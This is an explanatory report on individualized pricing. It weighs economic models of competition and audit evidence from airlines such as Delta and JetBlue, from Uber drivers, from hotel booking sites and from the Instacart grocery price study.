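A competitor can turn individualized pricing to the buyer's advantage. Suppose sellers A and B offer similar products that cost them nothing to supply, and both know that a particular buyer values A's at 10 and B's at 8. B is willing to cut its price to 0 to win the sale, which would give the buyer a surplus of 8. A has to leave the buyer at least as much, so it can charge only 2. In general, the buyer pays the seller's cost plus the difference between how much they value their favourite product and the next best.

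In a much-used 1988 model, Thisse and Vives found that when two rival sellers both individualize their prices, every buyer pays the same or less than under uniform pricing. They assumed that buyers' preferences are spread evenly between the two sellers. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) examines more general markets with any number of sellers. When more buyers are close to indifferent between sellers, uniform prices are already low because a small cut wins many customers. People strongly attached to one product then pay more under individualized pricing. But if everyone buys something under uniform prices and strong attachments are rarer than weak ones, buyers still gain in total and sellers lose.

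The result can reverse when uniform prices shut many people out of the market. Suppose each product costs 6 to supply. The buyer with valuations of 10 and 8 now pays 8. Someone who values A's product at 10 and B's at 5 pays the full 10, because B can't sell to them without making a loss. That person would pay 5 if the products cost nothing to supply. When both sellers can profitably serve a buyer, individualized pricing passes a cost increase on to the buyer in full, because the increase raises the lowest price the rival can offer. Sellers with uniform prices typically absorb part of the increase.

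Rhodes and Zhou simulated markets with two sellers and three different spreads of tastes. Individualized pricing left buyers worse off overall once the uniform price shut out about 18, 24 or 29 percent of them, depending on the spread. Sellers began to gain at somewhat lower percentages, so both sides were better off in between. Adding sellers helps buyers, but the number needed to keep them from losing varies a lot. Buyers lost with as many as six sellers in one simulation, but only with one or two in another.

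Sellers may individualize prices even when doing so lowers profits for all of them. If the tools cost nothing, no seller wants to be the only one not using them, because a seller that has them can always keep the same price for some customers and change it for the rest.

Buyers can do worst when only some sellers have data. Suppose seller B has no data and charges everyone 5, while seller A knows how much each buyer values both products and sets its prices after seeing B's. A buyer who values A's product at 10 and B's at 8 would get a surplus of 3 from B, so A can charge 7. That buyer would pay 2 if both sellers had data, and 5 if neither did and A also charged 5. A can also win a buyer who values B's product at 10 and A's at 8 by charging just under 3, and that buyer ends up with the product they like less. B would adjust its price in a real market, but Rhodes and Zhou found the same ranking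 in their simulations when most people buy. When costs are high and few people buy, consumer surplus under unequal data falls between the other two cases.

Amazon knows far more about shoppers than the small retailers who sell similar products on its site. When one seller has this advantage, a rule that made it share its data, or stopped it from individualizing prices, could help buyers. In *Surveillance Pricing*, a cautionary review, Jin and colleagues (2025) list market concentration among the dangers, along with lost privacy and sellers taking too much of the buyers' surplus. They also accept that individualized pricing could increase consumer surplus.

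In the long run, individualized prices also affect how many firms enter a market. Under Rhodes and Zhou's assumptions, a new firm earns exactly the extra value its product creates for the people who switch to it, so firms enter only when that value exceeds the cost of entry. Competition among entrants then passes the gains to buyers. But if a market has room for only one firm, buyers do better with a uniform price.

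In August 2026, the FTC wrote that research suggests buyers are less likely to benefit as individualized pricing becomes more sophisticated. Its citations include Jin's review and Rhodes and Zhou's result about sellers with unequal data. The claim is right about a single seller with perfect estimates, who takes the whole surplus. It is too simple when estimates are still imperfect, because Dubé and Misra found that extra data sometimes helped buyers. It can also be wrong when sellers compete. In Rhodes and Zhou's model, buyers gain from perfect data when every seller has them and nearly everyone buys.

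### Whether poorer buyers gain

The best argument for individualized pricing is that it lets people buy things they would otherwise go without. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, argues that real stores send discounts to customers who have shown they care about price, to keep them, rather than charging everyone the most they would pay. These customers often have lower incomes, and the savings are worth more to them.

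When the seller divides its customers into {10, 8, 6} and {4, 3}, the two people who get the film for 3 fit this description. The argument is stronger if the film hasn't been made yet. Suppose making it costs 20. A uniform price brings in at most 18, so nobody makes it. With two groups the seller collects 24, so the film gets made and buyers keep a surplus of 7. Even the buyers who value it at 10 and 8, who pay the higher price, are better off than under a ban on individualized prices.

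The Sling, a publication on competition policy, responds that people can be able to buy something without gaining from it. Someone willing to pay 2.65 dollars for a dozen eggs and charged 2.65 dollars is no better off than if they had kept the money. Likewise, the person who values the film at 3 and pays 3 gains nothing, while the person who values it at 4 and pays 3 gains 1. How much new customers gain therefore depends on how far the price falls below what they would pay, and better data shrink that difference. CCIA's case rests partly on sellers continuing to estimate badly what shoppers would pay.

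Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that price discrimination raises total welfare only if it significantly increases sales by serving people the seller previously left out. At ZipRecruiter, about 12 percent of prospective customers would have subscribed at the best uniform price, and about the same share would have subscribed under uncapped individualized prices.

The link between price sensitivity and income is also disputed. Richer people are probably willing to pay more for many products, but when sellers compete, the price depends on the gap between how much a buyer values their first and second choices. Rhodes and Zhou observe that someone who values both products highly, and is probably rich, may pay very little. A buyer who strongly prefers one product pays more, and may be rich too.

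Shoppers with few alternatives can be charged more, just as choosy shoppers can. Suppose a basket of groceries costs a shop 4 to supply. A shopper with a car values it at 10 from the nearest shop and at 9 from another shop across town. A poorer shopper without a car values it at 6 from the nearest shop, and at only 2 from the other after the bus fare. If both shops know all this, the shopper with the car pays 5, because the shop across town competes for the sale. The poorer shopper pays 6, even though the nearest shop knows that this shopper values the groceries less.

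ZipRecruiter's smaller customers tended to get lower prices, which supports CCIA's side, but those customers were companies, and the result may not hold for poor households. Dubé and Misra call for research on consumer goods and on buyers with different incomes. Contrary to CCIA, Hepner predicted in Senate testimony that the practice would widen economic inequality. To decide between the two views, researchers would need individualized prices matched to household incomes, which the ZipRecruiter data don't include. Some newer research does cover ordinary consumers. *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, from Microeconomic Insights, summarizes work on ride-hailing in which the price depends on what a passenger would pay for a shorter wait.

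## Evidence from travel: flights, rides and hotels

Travel is a natural place to look for individualized prices because passengers can't resell their tickets, and the same trip may be worth far more to one person than to another. Airlines also sell near-identical seats at many different fares, so an individualized fare would be hard to spot.

### How an airline sets a fare

Airlines have traditionally had one group of staff set a grid of fares and another decide which "buckets" remain available, as Leff (2026) explains in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs*. A bucket is a number of seats that the airline will sell at one fare under one set of conditions. In a letter to three senators, Delta (2025) said these conditions include how far ahead the customer books, how long they stay and whether they want a refundable ticket. Delta files its fares and their rules several times a day through ATPCO,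 a company that publishes them. The conditions separate travellers without identifying anyone. For example, someone who has to see a client tomorrow can't meet a 21-day advance purchase rule.

The staff who manage the buckets work from a forecast of demand. Suppose a plane has 100 seats, early bookers pay 100 dollars and late bookers pay 300. The airline expects between 1 and 30 late bookers, each number equally likely. It should hold a seat back for them as long as the seat will earn more than 100 dollars on average. The 20th seat it holds back will sell if at least 20 late bookers turn up. The chance of that is 11 in 30, so the seat earns 110 dollars on average. The 22nd has a chance of 9 in 30 and earns only 90. So the airline holds back about 20 seats and sells the other 80 for 100 dollars each.

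Analysts adjust fares with rules of thumb. *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes* (Constantin, 2026) gives the example of raising fares by 20 percent once a flight is a quarter full. Newer AI systems use dozens of variables and reprice continuously. Constantin expects these systems to raise fares on busy routes, where analysts used to underprice some seats, and sometimes to lower fares on quiet ones.

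Delta's stated goal goes further. Leff describes it as merging the two jobs into "offer management", in which the airline computes one price for one shopping request at one moment. The logit model shows what that could involve. A seat isn't free to sell, because the airline gives up whatever a later traveller might have paid for it. If that expected amount is c, the best fare is

p = c + 1/(b(1 − P))

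where P is again the chance of a sale at that price and b the traveller's sensitivity to price. With b = 0.01, the best fares are as follows.

| Expected value of the seat to the airline if unsold now (c) | Fare at which half of such travellers would buy | Best fare |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 257 |
| 150 | 200 | 290 |
| 100 | 300 | 300 |

If the plane fills up, c rises from 100 to 150 and the fare rises to 290. This is dynamic pricing, and the airline needs only pooled sales data to do it. If the plane doesn't fill up but the airline concludes that this traveller is keener than most, it uses individualized pricing and raises the fare to 300.

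An airline could make the second kind of adjustment without knowing about a family death. Leff lists what it could use instead, including the shopper's device, loyalty status, earlier searches in the same session, arrival through a company's travel portal, and the behaviour of similar shoppers. The dispute over Delta depends on whether all of these count as personal data.

### Delta and Fetcherr

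Delta began testing software from Fetcherr, an Israeli pricing company, and told investors about it in November 2024, when the software priced about 1 percent of Delta's network. Delta's president at the time, Glen Hauenstein, called it a "super analyst" that worked around the clock. Ivanova (2025), in *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI*, reported that he said it would lead to a price available "on that flight, on that time, to you, the individual." In July 2025 he said that the share had reached 3 percent of domestic business and that Delta aimed for 20 percent by the end of the year.

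Senators Ruben Gallego, Richard Blumenthal and Mark Warner wrote to Delta's chief executive that month, warning that fares would rise to each passenger's "pain point" (Senator Warner's office, 2025). They relied on executives' statements. Hauenstein had spoken of predicting what people would pay for premium products, and Fetcherr's chief executive had said the company trained its technology on "all the data we can get our hands on". The senators also quoted the phrase "personal demand curve", which came from an investor, not from anyone at Delta. They cited no fare that had changed because of who the passenger was.

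Delta replied on July 31, 2025 that it had never used, was not testing and did not plan any fare product "that targets customers with individualized prices based on personal data". It said that it gave Fetcherr no personal information, that the software used aggregated purchasing data, and that analysts oversaw the software's recommendations. Anyone could also compare fares on Delta's website without signing in.

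Some of what Hauenstein told investors supports this account. AirlineGeeks' *Delta Expanding Use of AI to Set Ticket Prices* quotes him saying that the software simulated prices "given the same inputs that an analyst sees today". Analysts who manage thousands of flights work with bookings and competitors' fares, not with one passenger's history. But "to you, the individual" is a strange way to describe a fare that everyone else can buy. Senator Gallego complained in a statement that Delta told investors one thing and the public another, and said it would be welcome news if Delta did use only aggregated data.

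Delta's denial covers its plans as well as its current practice, so Leff isn't quite fair to say that it avoided the question about plans. The gap in the denial is the term "personal data". An airline could use details of the device and the search session, but no name, to compute a separate offer for each request, and then say that it had used no personal data. In November 2025, twenty-four members of the House of Representatives asked Delta to define the term and to say whether it individualized prices using any data, "whether 'personal' or not", in a letter published by Representative García's office (2025). They also wrote that a Yale study found that individualized pricing raises airline revenue by up to 5 percent, but the paper they cited is called *Dynamic Price Competition*, so the figure may refer to a different practice.

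Delta's executives had become quieter about the subject by 2026. In Delta's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), they opened with remarks on AI that tracks baggage and an AI assistant in the Delta app, and didn't mention Fetcherr. In August, chief executive Ed Bastian said on a podcast that AI could help raise Delta's profit margin from 10 to 15 percent, mostly through lower costs but also through better decisions about "different buckets". Leff's headline presented this as a different ticket price for every passenger, which Bastian hadn't said. The airlines' trade group, Airlines for America, had endorsed a ban on surveillance pricing. *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing* (Maharishi, 2026) reported that the group's head told a House hearing in June that he supported a ban "100%", but insisted that no airline used the practice.

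The most direct challenge to Delta's denial was a proposed class action that eight plaintiffs filed in federal court in Georgia in December 2026 against Delta, Fetcherr and the travel technology company Sabre. Novak (2026), in *Delta Air Lines Sued Over Alleged AI Surveillance Pricing*, reported their claim that Delta gives customer data to Fetcherr and Sabre, whose AI systems help decide what each person pays and which offers they see. The plaintiffs pointed to Delta's privacy policy, under which the airline collects information from public records, financial institutions and credit checking agencies. Delta repeated its 2025 denial almost word for word.

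The privacy policy is good evidence that Delta holds such data but weak evidence that the data affect fares, because airlines also use customer data for marketing, fraud checks and loyalty schemes. The plaintiffs' claim that Delta sends profiles to Fetcherr contradicts Delta's letter to the senators. Contracts and data feeds would show which is true, if the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand them.

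### JetBlue, United and the funeral fare

In April 2026 a JetBlue customer complained on X that a fare had risen by $230 in a day while he was trying to get to a funeral. JetBlue's account told him to try clearing his "cache and cookies or booking with an incognito window", according to a letter by lawmakers from Representative Casar's office (2026). That advice makes sense only if the airline's website remembers visitors and charges them more. JetBlue said its employee was wrong. In a statement printed by Fortune (2026), the company said its fares did not depend on cached data or other personal information and could change whenever other people bought seats.

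The reply is weak evidence of individualized pricing. Clearing cookies is common advice among travellers, and someone answering complaints on social media may not know how the pricing system works. The fare could also have jumped 230 dollars in a day because the last seat in a cheap fare class sold. JetBlue's explanation fits the facts, but they don't rule out individualized pricing.

A customer named Andrew Phillips sued within days. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Accuses JetBlue of Using Customers’ Personal Data to Raise Air Fares* (2026) describes his claim that JetBlue uses hidden trackers and shares data with companies whose programs help it decide when to raise fares. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that Phillips concedes that surveillance pricing is legal in the United States. His case rests on the claim that JetBlue collected the data without adequate consent, and he seeks damages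 in amounts set by a federal privacy statute. He could therefore win substantial damages without proving that any fare changed, and the case might end without settling whether JetBlue used personal data to raise fares.

There is less evidence about United. The FTC's October 2026 inquiry covers it along with Delta and JetBlue, but Airways' *FTC Demands Pricing Data From Delta, United and JetBlue* notes that such an order does not establish any wrongdoing. American Airlines' chief executive, Robert Isom, said early on that using AI to trick customers was inappropriate and that American would not do it, according to Travel Weekly's *Delta responds to AI pricing controversy*.

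Leff argues that travellers would be safe even if airlines did individualize fares, because if one airline charged a bereaved passenger too much, another would see a profitable customer and undercut it. This is plausible on routes that several airlines fly. It fails where only one does, and it's weaker where only one airline has data on the passenger, the situation in which Rhodes and Zhou found that buyers can do worst. The argument also depends on airlines competing hard. In November 2026 two ticket buyers sued six large carriers, including Delta, United and JetBlue, alleging that the carriers had kept fares high by sharing pricing information through ATPCO. The suit, described in Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*, is about coordination, not individualized fares. But if the plaintiffs are right, passengers can rely less on a rival to undercut a high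 fare.

### Rides and the price of a shorter wait

Ride-hailing gives researchers a record of customers choosing between price and time, which airlines don't. The economist Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues used such a record in work published in 2025. They studied a platform where drivers bid for each trip and the rider picks from several offers with different prices and waiting times.

A rider's choice between a faster car and a cheaper one shows something about how much that rider values time. Suppose one car can arrive in 3 minutes for 14 dollars and another in 9 minutes for 11. A rider who takes the faster car pays 3 dollars to save 6 minutes, and so values an hour at 30 dollars or more, while a rider who waits values it at 30 dollars or less. After many trips with different gaps in price and time, the estimate for each rider becomes fairly narrow. The platform could then charge an impatient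 rider more for the fast car.

Buchholz and colleagues simulated individualized fares, allowing drivers to change their bids in response. Riders as a group lost surplus, while the platform and the drivers gained more than the riders lost. They also simulated a platform that ignored who the rider was and charged according to how soon the car would arrive. It captured much of the extra profit, and riders were better off. Like an airline's advance purchase rule, this pricing charges impatient people more because of what they choose, not because of what the seller has recorded about them. Nobody in the study paid an individualized fare, so it can't show how riders would react to finding out about one.

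Engineers have also designed such fares for shared rides. *Adaptive Optimisation of Ride-Pooling Personalised Fares in a Stochastic Framework* (2025) tests a design on simulated travellers in Manhattan. The service gives each traveller a personal discount and adjusts the discounts from day to day as it learns. The travellers fall into four classes, and the most hurried class values its time more than three times as highly as the least hurried.

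The best recent evidence of what a real company has done comes from drivers. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and Datta (2025) worked with drivers and trade union organisers in the United Kingdom to collect the records of 258 Uber drivers, covering 1.5 million trips. They compared the drivers' records from before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. Afterwards, drivers earned less and spent more time waiting for jobs, while Uber kept a larger cut. Pay also became less predictable, and the gap between better-paid and worse-paid drivers widened.

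The data cover many trips but few drivers, and those drivers volunteered for a project run with unions, so they may have been unhappier than most drivers. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effects of the new pricing from those of anything else that changed at the same time, such as the number of drivers on the road.

Drivers' records also cannot reveal whether Uber individualizes fares. If a driver receives 12 pounds for a trip, the passenger might have paid 16 or 20. Uber's cut would grow if it had identified passengers who would pay 20, but it would also grow if it charged everyone 18 or paid drivers less. Telling these apart would require comparing the fares offered to two passengers who asked for the same trip at the same moment. Novak's example of a ride company that charges more when a passenger's phone battery is running low is also hypothetical. The FTC's inquiry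 may produce better evidence because it covers workers' pay as well as consumers' prices, according to Law360's *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing*.

### Hotels and the order of results

A booking site can get a customer to spend more on a hotel by raising the price of a room for that person, or by listing expensive rooms first without changing any prices, as Orbitz did for Mac users in 2012.

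Changing the order of hotels can hurt a customer more than secretly raising a price. Suppose a visitor values three hotels at 150, 185 and 210 dollars, and their prices are 120, 160 and 200. The cheapest hotel gives the visitor the largest surplus, or value minus price, of 30 dollars. If the site secretly raises that hotel's price to 140, the visitor switches to the middle one and still has a surplus of 25. If the site leaves prices alone but lists the most expensive hotel first, and the visitor books it without scrolling, the surplus is only 10. Other hotels limit what a site can gain by raising one price, but they don't protect a customer who never sees them. The visitor can undo the ranking by sorting the page by price, but can't undo a hidden surcharge that way.

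Showing customers hotels in a different order can also help them. If Mac users prefer more upscale hotels, listing those first saves them time. A visitor who values the most expensive hotel at 260 gets a surplus of 60 from it and would be glad to see it first. To judge a ranking, an outsider would need to know whether the site was predicting what the customer would like or how much the customer would tolerate paying, and both predictions can produce the same list. The flight recommendations in the inbox experiment by Priyanshu and colleagues are similarly hard to judge, because the models steered richer users to more expensive flights without changing any fare.

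Ivanova writes that around 2015 some travel sites showed different prices for the same itinerary depending on details such as the shopper's browser. One of Fetcherr's founders said in 2022 that, once established with airlines, the company would move on to "hospitality, car rentals, cruises, whatever".

### Grading the claims

The table grades the main claims about travel as they stood in December 2026. A claim counts as demonstrated if the company has admitted it. A denial leaves the claim open, because so far only the companies have seen the data.

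| Claim | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delta uses AI to recommend some fares | Demonstrated | Delta's statements to investors and senators |
| Delta sends passengers' profiles to Fetcherr to set fares | Alleged and denied | The December 2026 lawsuit, against Delta's 2025 letter |
| JetBlue raises fares for returning visitors | Alleged and denied | One employee's reply, which JetBlue withdrew, and a lawsuit |
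| Airlines vary offers by device or search history | Untested | Hauenstein's stated goal, and Leff's list of what is possible |
| Uber's cut rose and drivers' pay fell after dynamic pricing | Demonstrated for 258 UK drivers | Binns and colleagues |
| Uber charges riders different fares for the same trip at the same moment | Untested | Drivers' records can't settle it |
| Riders as a group lose when fares depend on their value of time | Simulated only | Buchholz and colleagues |
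| Orbitz ordered hotels by the visitor's device | Demonstrated, in 2012 | The order changed but the room prices did not |

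## Evidence from retail and how outsiders test for it

The evidence on travel came mostly from companies' own statements and from the people suing them. In retail, outsiders have collected much of the evidence themselves, because anyone can check a price on a shop's website and then check it again posing as a different shopper. Finding two prices for one product is easier than showing that the seller charged two people differently because of what it knew about them.

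### How to show that a price depends on the person

A researcher who suspects that a shop's website charges people more when they browse on a phone can load the same pages on a phone and a laptop, keep everything else the same, and compare the prices. But prices on large sites also differ for other reasons. A price may change between the two requests, or two of the company's servers may hold slightly different price lists.

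Hannak, Soeller and colleagues dealt with this by running one of the profiles twice in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, their study of 16 American sites in the spring of 2014. In the phone example, the researcher would send three requests at once, from the phone, the laptop and a second laptop set up identically to the first. Because the two laptops are identical to the site, any difference between their results is noise.

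Suppose a researcher checks 500 prices on two laptops and a phone. The two laptops show different prices for 2 of them, or 0.4 percent, while the phone and the first laptop show different prices for 12, or 2.4 percent. The device then accounts for about 2 percentage points, or 10 prices, but the researcher can't tell which 10 of the 12. The method gives a rate and can't prove anything about a single purchase, and a pair of screenshots with different prices is even weaker evidence.

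The duplicate account measures noise from any source, including ones the researcher hasn't thought of. Researchers also try to remove the sources they know about.

| Other explanation for a price difference | How researchers rule it out |
|---|---|
| The shop charges more in some places | Send every request from one place, or have every volunteer choose the same store |
| The price changed, or stock ran out, between two requests | Send all the requests at the same moment |
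| The site's computers hold different price lists | Direct all the requests to the same computer |
| Tax, delivery or currency differs | Compare prices in one currency before tax and delivery |
| The site is testing prices at random | Run identical accounts side by side, and check whether clearing the cookies changes the result |

Location is a confound only if the researcher is testing for the effect of something else. A chain that charges more in its city stores charges everyone in those stores the same, but a website that works out where a visitor lives and sets prices accordingly is using data about that visitor. In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that the office supplies chain Staples was charging its users different prices depending on where they were, according to The Conversation.

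Random tests are the hardest explanation to rule out because they can look like personalization. A site puts each visitor in a group at random, records the group in a cookie, and shows that visitor the group's version on every visit, so two people can compare screens for a week and see a steady difference. On the travel site Expedia, Hannak and colleagues found that a control account and its identical twin never got the same hotel results, although each consistently matched other accounts that were set up differently. An account that deleted its cookies after every search landed in one group 62 percent of the time, in a second 21 percent and in a third 9 percent, while the rest of its results matched no group. If the site had been reacting to this account's characteristics, it would have treated the account the same way each time.

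Expedia confirmed that it ran extensive tests on its users. The tests changed which hotels appeared first, and two of the groups saw more expensive hotels near the top, so a random test can still cost a shopper money. Hannak and colleagues counted this as personalization because a cookie triggered it. But an individualized price has to draw on data about the person, which a randomly assigned cookie doesn't contain.

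### What the early audits found

In an earlier study, *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013), Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues gave 340 volunteers a browser extension that recorded prices as they shopped. The researchers then checked the sites with the largest price differences from several locations and with several browser settings. They couldn't explain the differences by currency, shipping or tax. But they had no duplicate accounts, so they couldn't fully separate personalization from noise, and most of the differences they found depended on location.

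Hannak and colleagues ran two experiments, covering ten general retailers and six travel sites. For the first, they paid 300 people a dollar each to run 20 searches on each of several sites in their own browsers, with their own cookies. Each search passed through the researchers' computer, which immediately sent the same search twice more from clean browsers. On most sites, fewer than 0.5 percent of products had inconsistent prices. Counting changes in price and ranking, they found some personalization at four of the retailers and five of the travel sites. Where prices differed, the sites quoted the real people more on average than the clean browsers, sometimes by hundreds of dollars. One site showed a person a hotel at 633 dollars and showed both clean browsers the same hotel at 565.

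This experiment couldn't reveal the cause, because a real person differs from a clean browser in device, cookies, account and history all at once. So in the second experiment the researchers used fake accounts that differed in one trait.

| Site | Trait that mattered | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | Being logged in | About 5% of hotels were cheaper, by 12 dollars on average |
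| Travelocity | Using an Apple mobile device | About 5% of hotels were cheaper, by about 15 dollars |
| Home Depot | Using an Android phone | About 6% of prices differed, and were 41 cents higher on average |
| Home Depot | Using any phone | More expensive products appeared first |
| Priceline | Past clicks and bookings | Hotels appeared in a different order, unrelated to price |

The largest price differences were discounts, which Cheaptickets and Orbitz labelled "Members Only" and Travelocity left unlabelled. The Home Depot result may come from how the company built separate sites for phones and computers.

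In the experiment that came closest to testing willingness to pay, researchers created accounts on several travel sites and used each for a week to click on or book either the most expensive or the cheapest option. The hotel bookings averaged 329 dollars a night for the expensive group and 108 for the cheap one. Afterwards no site charged the two groups different prices for the same room or car, so the experiment didn't explain the higher prices quoted to real people. Expedia said that it did not individualize prices for rental cars and couldn't account for the differences in the data. The sites may have been responding to years of history that a week of fake bookings can't reproduce, or to some trait that the second experiment didn't vary.

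The European Commission's *Consumer market study on online market segmentation through personalised pricing/offers* (2018) covered 160 websites selling televisions, sports shoes, hotel rooms and airline tickets in eight countries. Shoppers compared what they saw when a site could use information about them with what they saw when it couldn't. Identical products had different prices in 6 percent of comparisons, and the median difference was less than 1.6 percent. The prices were not systematically higher or lower when the site had information, according to the European Union's note to the OECD, and arriving through a price-comparison site affected them most. Changes in ranking were far more common, occurring on 61 percent of the sites, including 92 percent of those selling airline tickets.

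Britain's consumer authorities found no individualized prices in 2013 or 2017, and French regulators found none in 2014 when they looked at prices based on internet addresses, according to OECD (2018). When the Commission asked retailers directly, 87 percent said they did not set prices by tracking individual customers and 2 percent said they did or had done. *Personalised Pricing in German E-Commerce*, an audit by the consumer group Verbraucherzentrale Brandenburg, found no evidence of individualized prices at most of the 16 retailers it monitored. Two set prices by location, and prices on Amazon differed by device.

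These results are good evidence that few large sites openly showed people different list prices in the 2010s. They are much weaker evidence about 2026, since sellers can now buy the tools that the FTC studied. The FTC warned that its pricing results should be interpreted carefully because the technology was developing quickly and was hard to detect.

### The Instacart study

In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups tested prices on the grocery delivery service Instacart. They published the results that December as Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). In four tests, volunteers on a video call opened Instacart at the same time, chose the same store, and put the same 18 to 20 products in their baskets. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. The researchers held a fifth test in a conference room in Washington so that everyone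 was in the same place. The results looked the same, which rules out the shopper's location as the main cause of the price differences.

Prices came in from 437 people, but the researchers could use only 193 of the submissions because many of the others had missing screenshots, the wrong product or the wrong store. In the usable submissions, 74 percent of products had more than one price. The gap between the lowest and highest price for those products averaged 13 percent and reached 23 percent. A dozen eggs at one Safeway had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Basket totals differed less, because few shoppers got the highest price on everything.

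| Store | Lowest basket total | Highest basket total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Another Safeway, Washington | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

The study put the average difference at about 7 percent, slightly more than these totals imply. It applied this to the 17,424 dollars that Instacart says a family of four spends on groceries in a year, and got a difference of about 1,200 dollars. A family would pay that much more than its neighbours only if it always got the highest prices and they always got the lowest. If Instacart reshuffled the groups from time to time, most of the difference would average out.

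Instacart said that the prices came from short, randomized tests by ten retailers, and that it assigned customers to test groups at random by product category and location, without using personal or demographic data. It also said that most customers saw the standard price. Several of the study's findings fit this account. Most shoppers in each test fell into a few groups, between four and seven at the stores where the study gives a number, and everyone in a group saw identical prices. At one store, the shopper with the cheapest basket had the highest price for both peanut butter and carrots. Random tests on separate products would produce this mix of prices, but a seller that had judged the shopper to be sensitive to price would have had little reason to set it.

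The researchers also checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted what a shopper was charged, and found no meaningful link. The sample size limits how small a gap they could detect. Suppose totals for a 100-dollar basket typically stray from the average by 2.50 dollars, roughly the spread at the North Canton Target. If the 193 shoppers split evenly into a richer and a poorer half, the average totals of the two halves would typically differ by about 36 cents through chance alone. The study would then usually detect a real gap of a dollar but often miss one of 50 cents. The evidence on shopping history is weaker, because the researchers hadn't asked the Safeway shoppers about it and some volunteers had just opened their accounts, so Instacart had little data on them.

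The study shows that Instacart charged people different prices, but gives no evidence that it chose the prices using data about them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) and other advocacy groups blurred the two in a February 2026 comment to the FTC, which cited the study and said Instacart had been using personalized pricing at several major grocers. Their suspicion is understandable, because when Instacart bought the testing software Eversight in 2022, it said that it could include customers' age, income and purchase history in its experiments. Random tests can also be a first step toward individualized prices. But Instacart's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the software showed which categories of products customers were more price-sensitive about, and a seller can use that information to set uniform prices.

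Instacart's account was weaker on who set the prices. It said retailers set and control their own prices on the platform. Target, whose stores were two of the five, replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been evaluating how large that charge should be.

The study also found a practice that misled shoppers even when they all paid the same price. Everyone at one Safeway saw a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price next to it was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59, depending on the shopper.

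On December 22, Instacart said it was ending the program, according to the Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). In its announcement, Instacart promised that families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would "see the same prices — period", and said that retailers could no longer use Eversight to test item prices on Instacart. Retailers could still charge different prices at different stores. Instacart said the tests it ended ignored personal data, but it kept its promotions, discounts and loyalty offers, including those that food brands pay for. It had told the researchers that brands using its advertising product may use behavioral data to decide on discounts.

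### Loyalty offers, apps and shelf labels

A loyalty price that every member gets, like the member rates at Cheaptickets, is a group discount, but some shops choose each member's offers from that person's record. Groundwork Collaborative points to a Consumer Reports investigation of personalized coupons at the supermarket chain Kroger. According to Instacart's own documents, retailers and brands can target offers based on whether people are new customers, how close they are to a competing store, and how they shop in person. Critics fear that shops will identify their most dependable customers and stop giving them discounts, as in the FTC's pharmacy example. The outside evidence for that is still thin. The *Washington Post* writer whose Starbucks discounts shrank was one customer, and a shop might send fewer coupons to regulars for other reasons. The question matters more as cities pass bans,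 because New York City's bill exempts legitimate and transparent loyalty programs (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*).

In the best-known case of an app price changing inside a store, a Minnesota television station documented a price jump in Target's app. Geoghegan and colleagues attribute it to an inference about the customer, but the app may have switched from the website's price to that store's shelf price, as it would for anyone who walked in. A researcher could test this by carrying phones logged in to a new account and a long-standing one into the store together. If both prices rise by the same amount, the app is responding only to location. If only the long-standing customer's price rises, the app is using that customer's record.

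Some stores have also put screens on shopping carts. Instacart began offering such carts to retailers in 2024, and they show offers based on the shopper's history and location in the store. This use of personal data for offers is documented, but showing whether people who get no offers pay more than they otherwise would have would require comparing receipts.

Electronic shelf labels are small screens that replace paper price tags, so a store can change a price without sending anyone to the shelf. Phillips (2026), in *Customer concern growing as US retailers adopt next-generation pricing tools*, reported in October that shoppers were increasingly uneasy about high-tech pricing in grocery stores, department stores and restaurants. The labels can make dynamic pricing much easier, such as raising the price of ice cream on a hot afternoon. But two people looking at the same label see the same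 price. To charge them differently, the store would have to recognize a shopper standing alone in the aisle, or show everyone the same price and apply a private discount at the till. The labels did not affect the Instacart results, because none of the five stores had them in September 2025.

### What audits miss

An audit compares the prices on the page, so it misses private coupons. Hannak and colleagues left coupons and hidden prices out of their study, and the Instacart researchers didn't collect service fees. To find private discounts, researchers would need either the seller's records or shoppers to share their emails and receipts, as Uber drivers shared their trip records.

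Another weakness of fake accounts is that they can represent only a few kinds of customer. If a seller's model uses 20 yes-or-no facts about a customer, there are more than a million possible combinations, and a researcher might test a dozen. Hannak and colleagues could build up a booking history on travel sites, where they could cancel reservations, but not at ordinary shops, where they would have had to buy goods and return them. Volunteers have real histories, but the researcher can't tell which part of a history affected the price. An audit that finds no individualized pricing therefore can't rule it out.

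New York has instead tried to get the information from sellers. Since November 2025, the state has required businesses that set a price using a customer's personal data to say so next to the price. Some online shoppers saw the notices during that year's Black Friday sales, according to TechSpot. Uber said it was showing the notice to New Yorkers but called the law "poorly drafted and ambiguous" (Ha, 2025, *New York state law takes aim at personalized pricing*). Ha added that it was still unclear how common personalized pricing was among online retailers.

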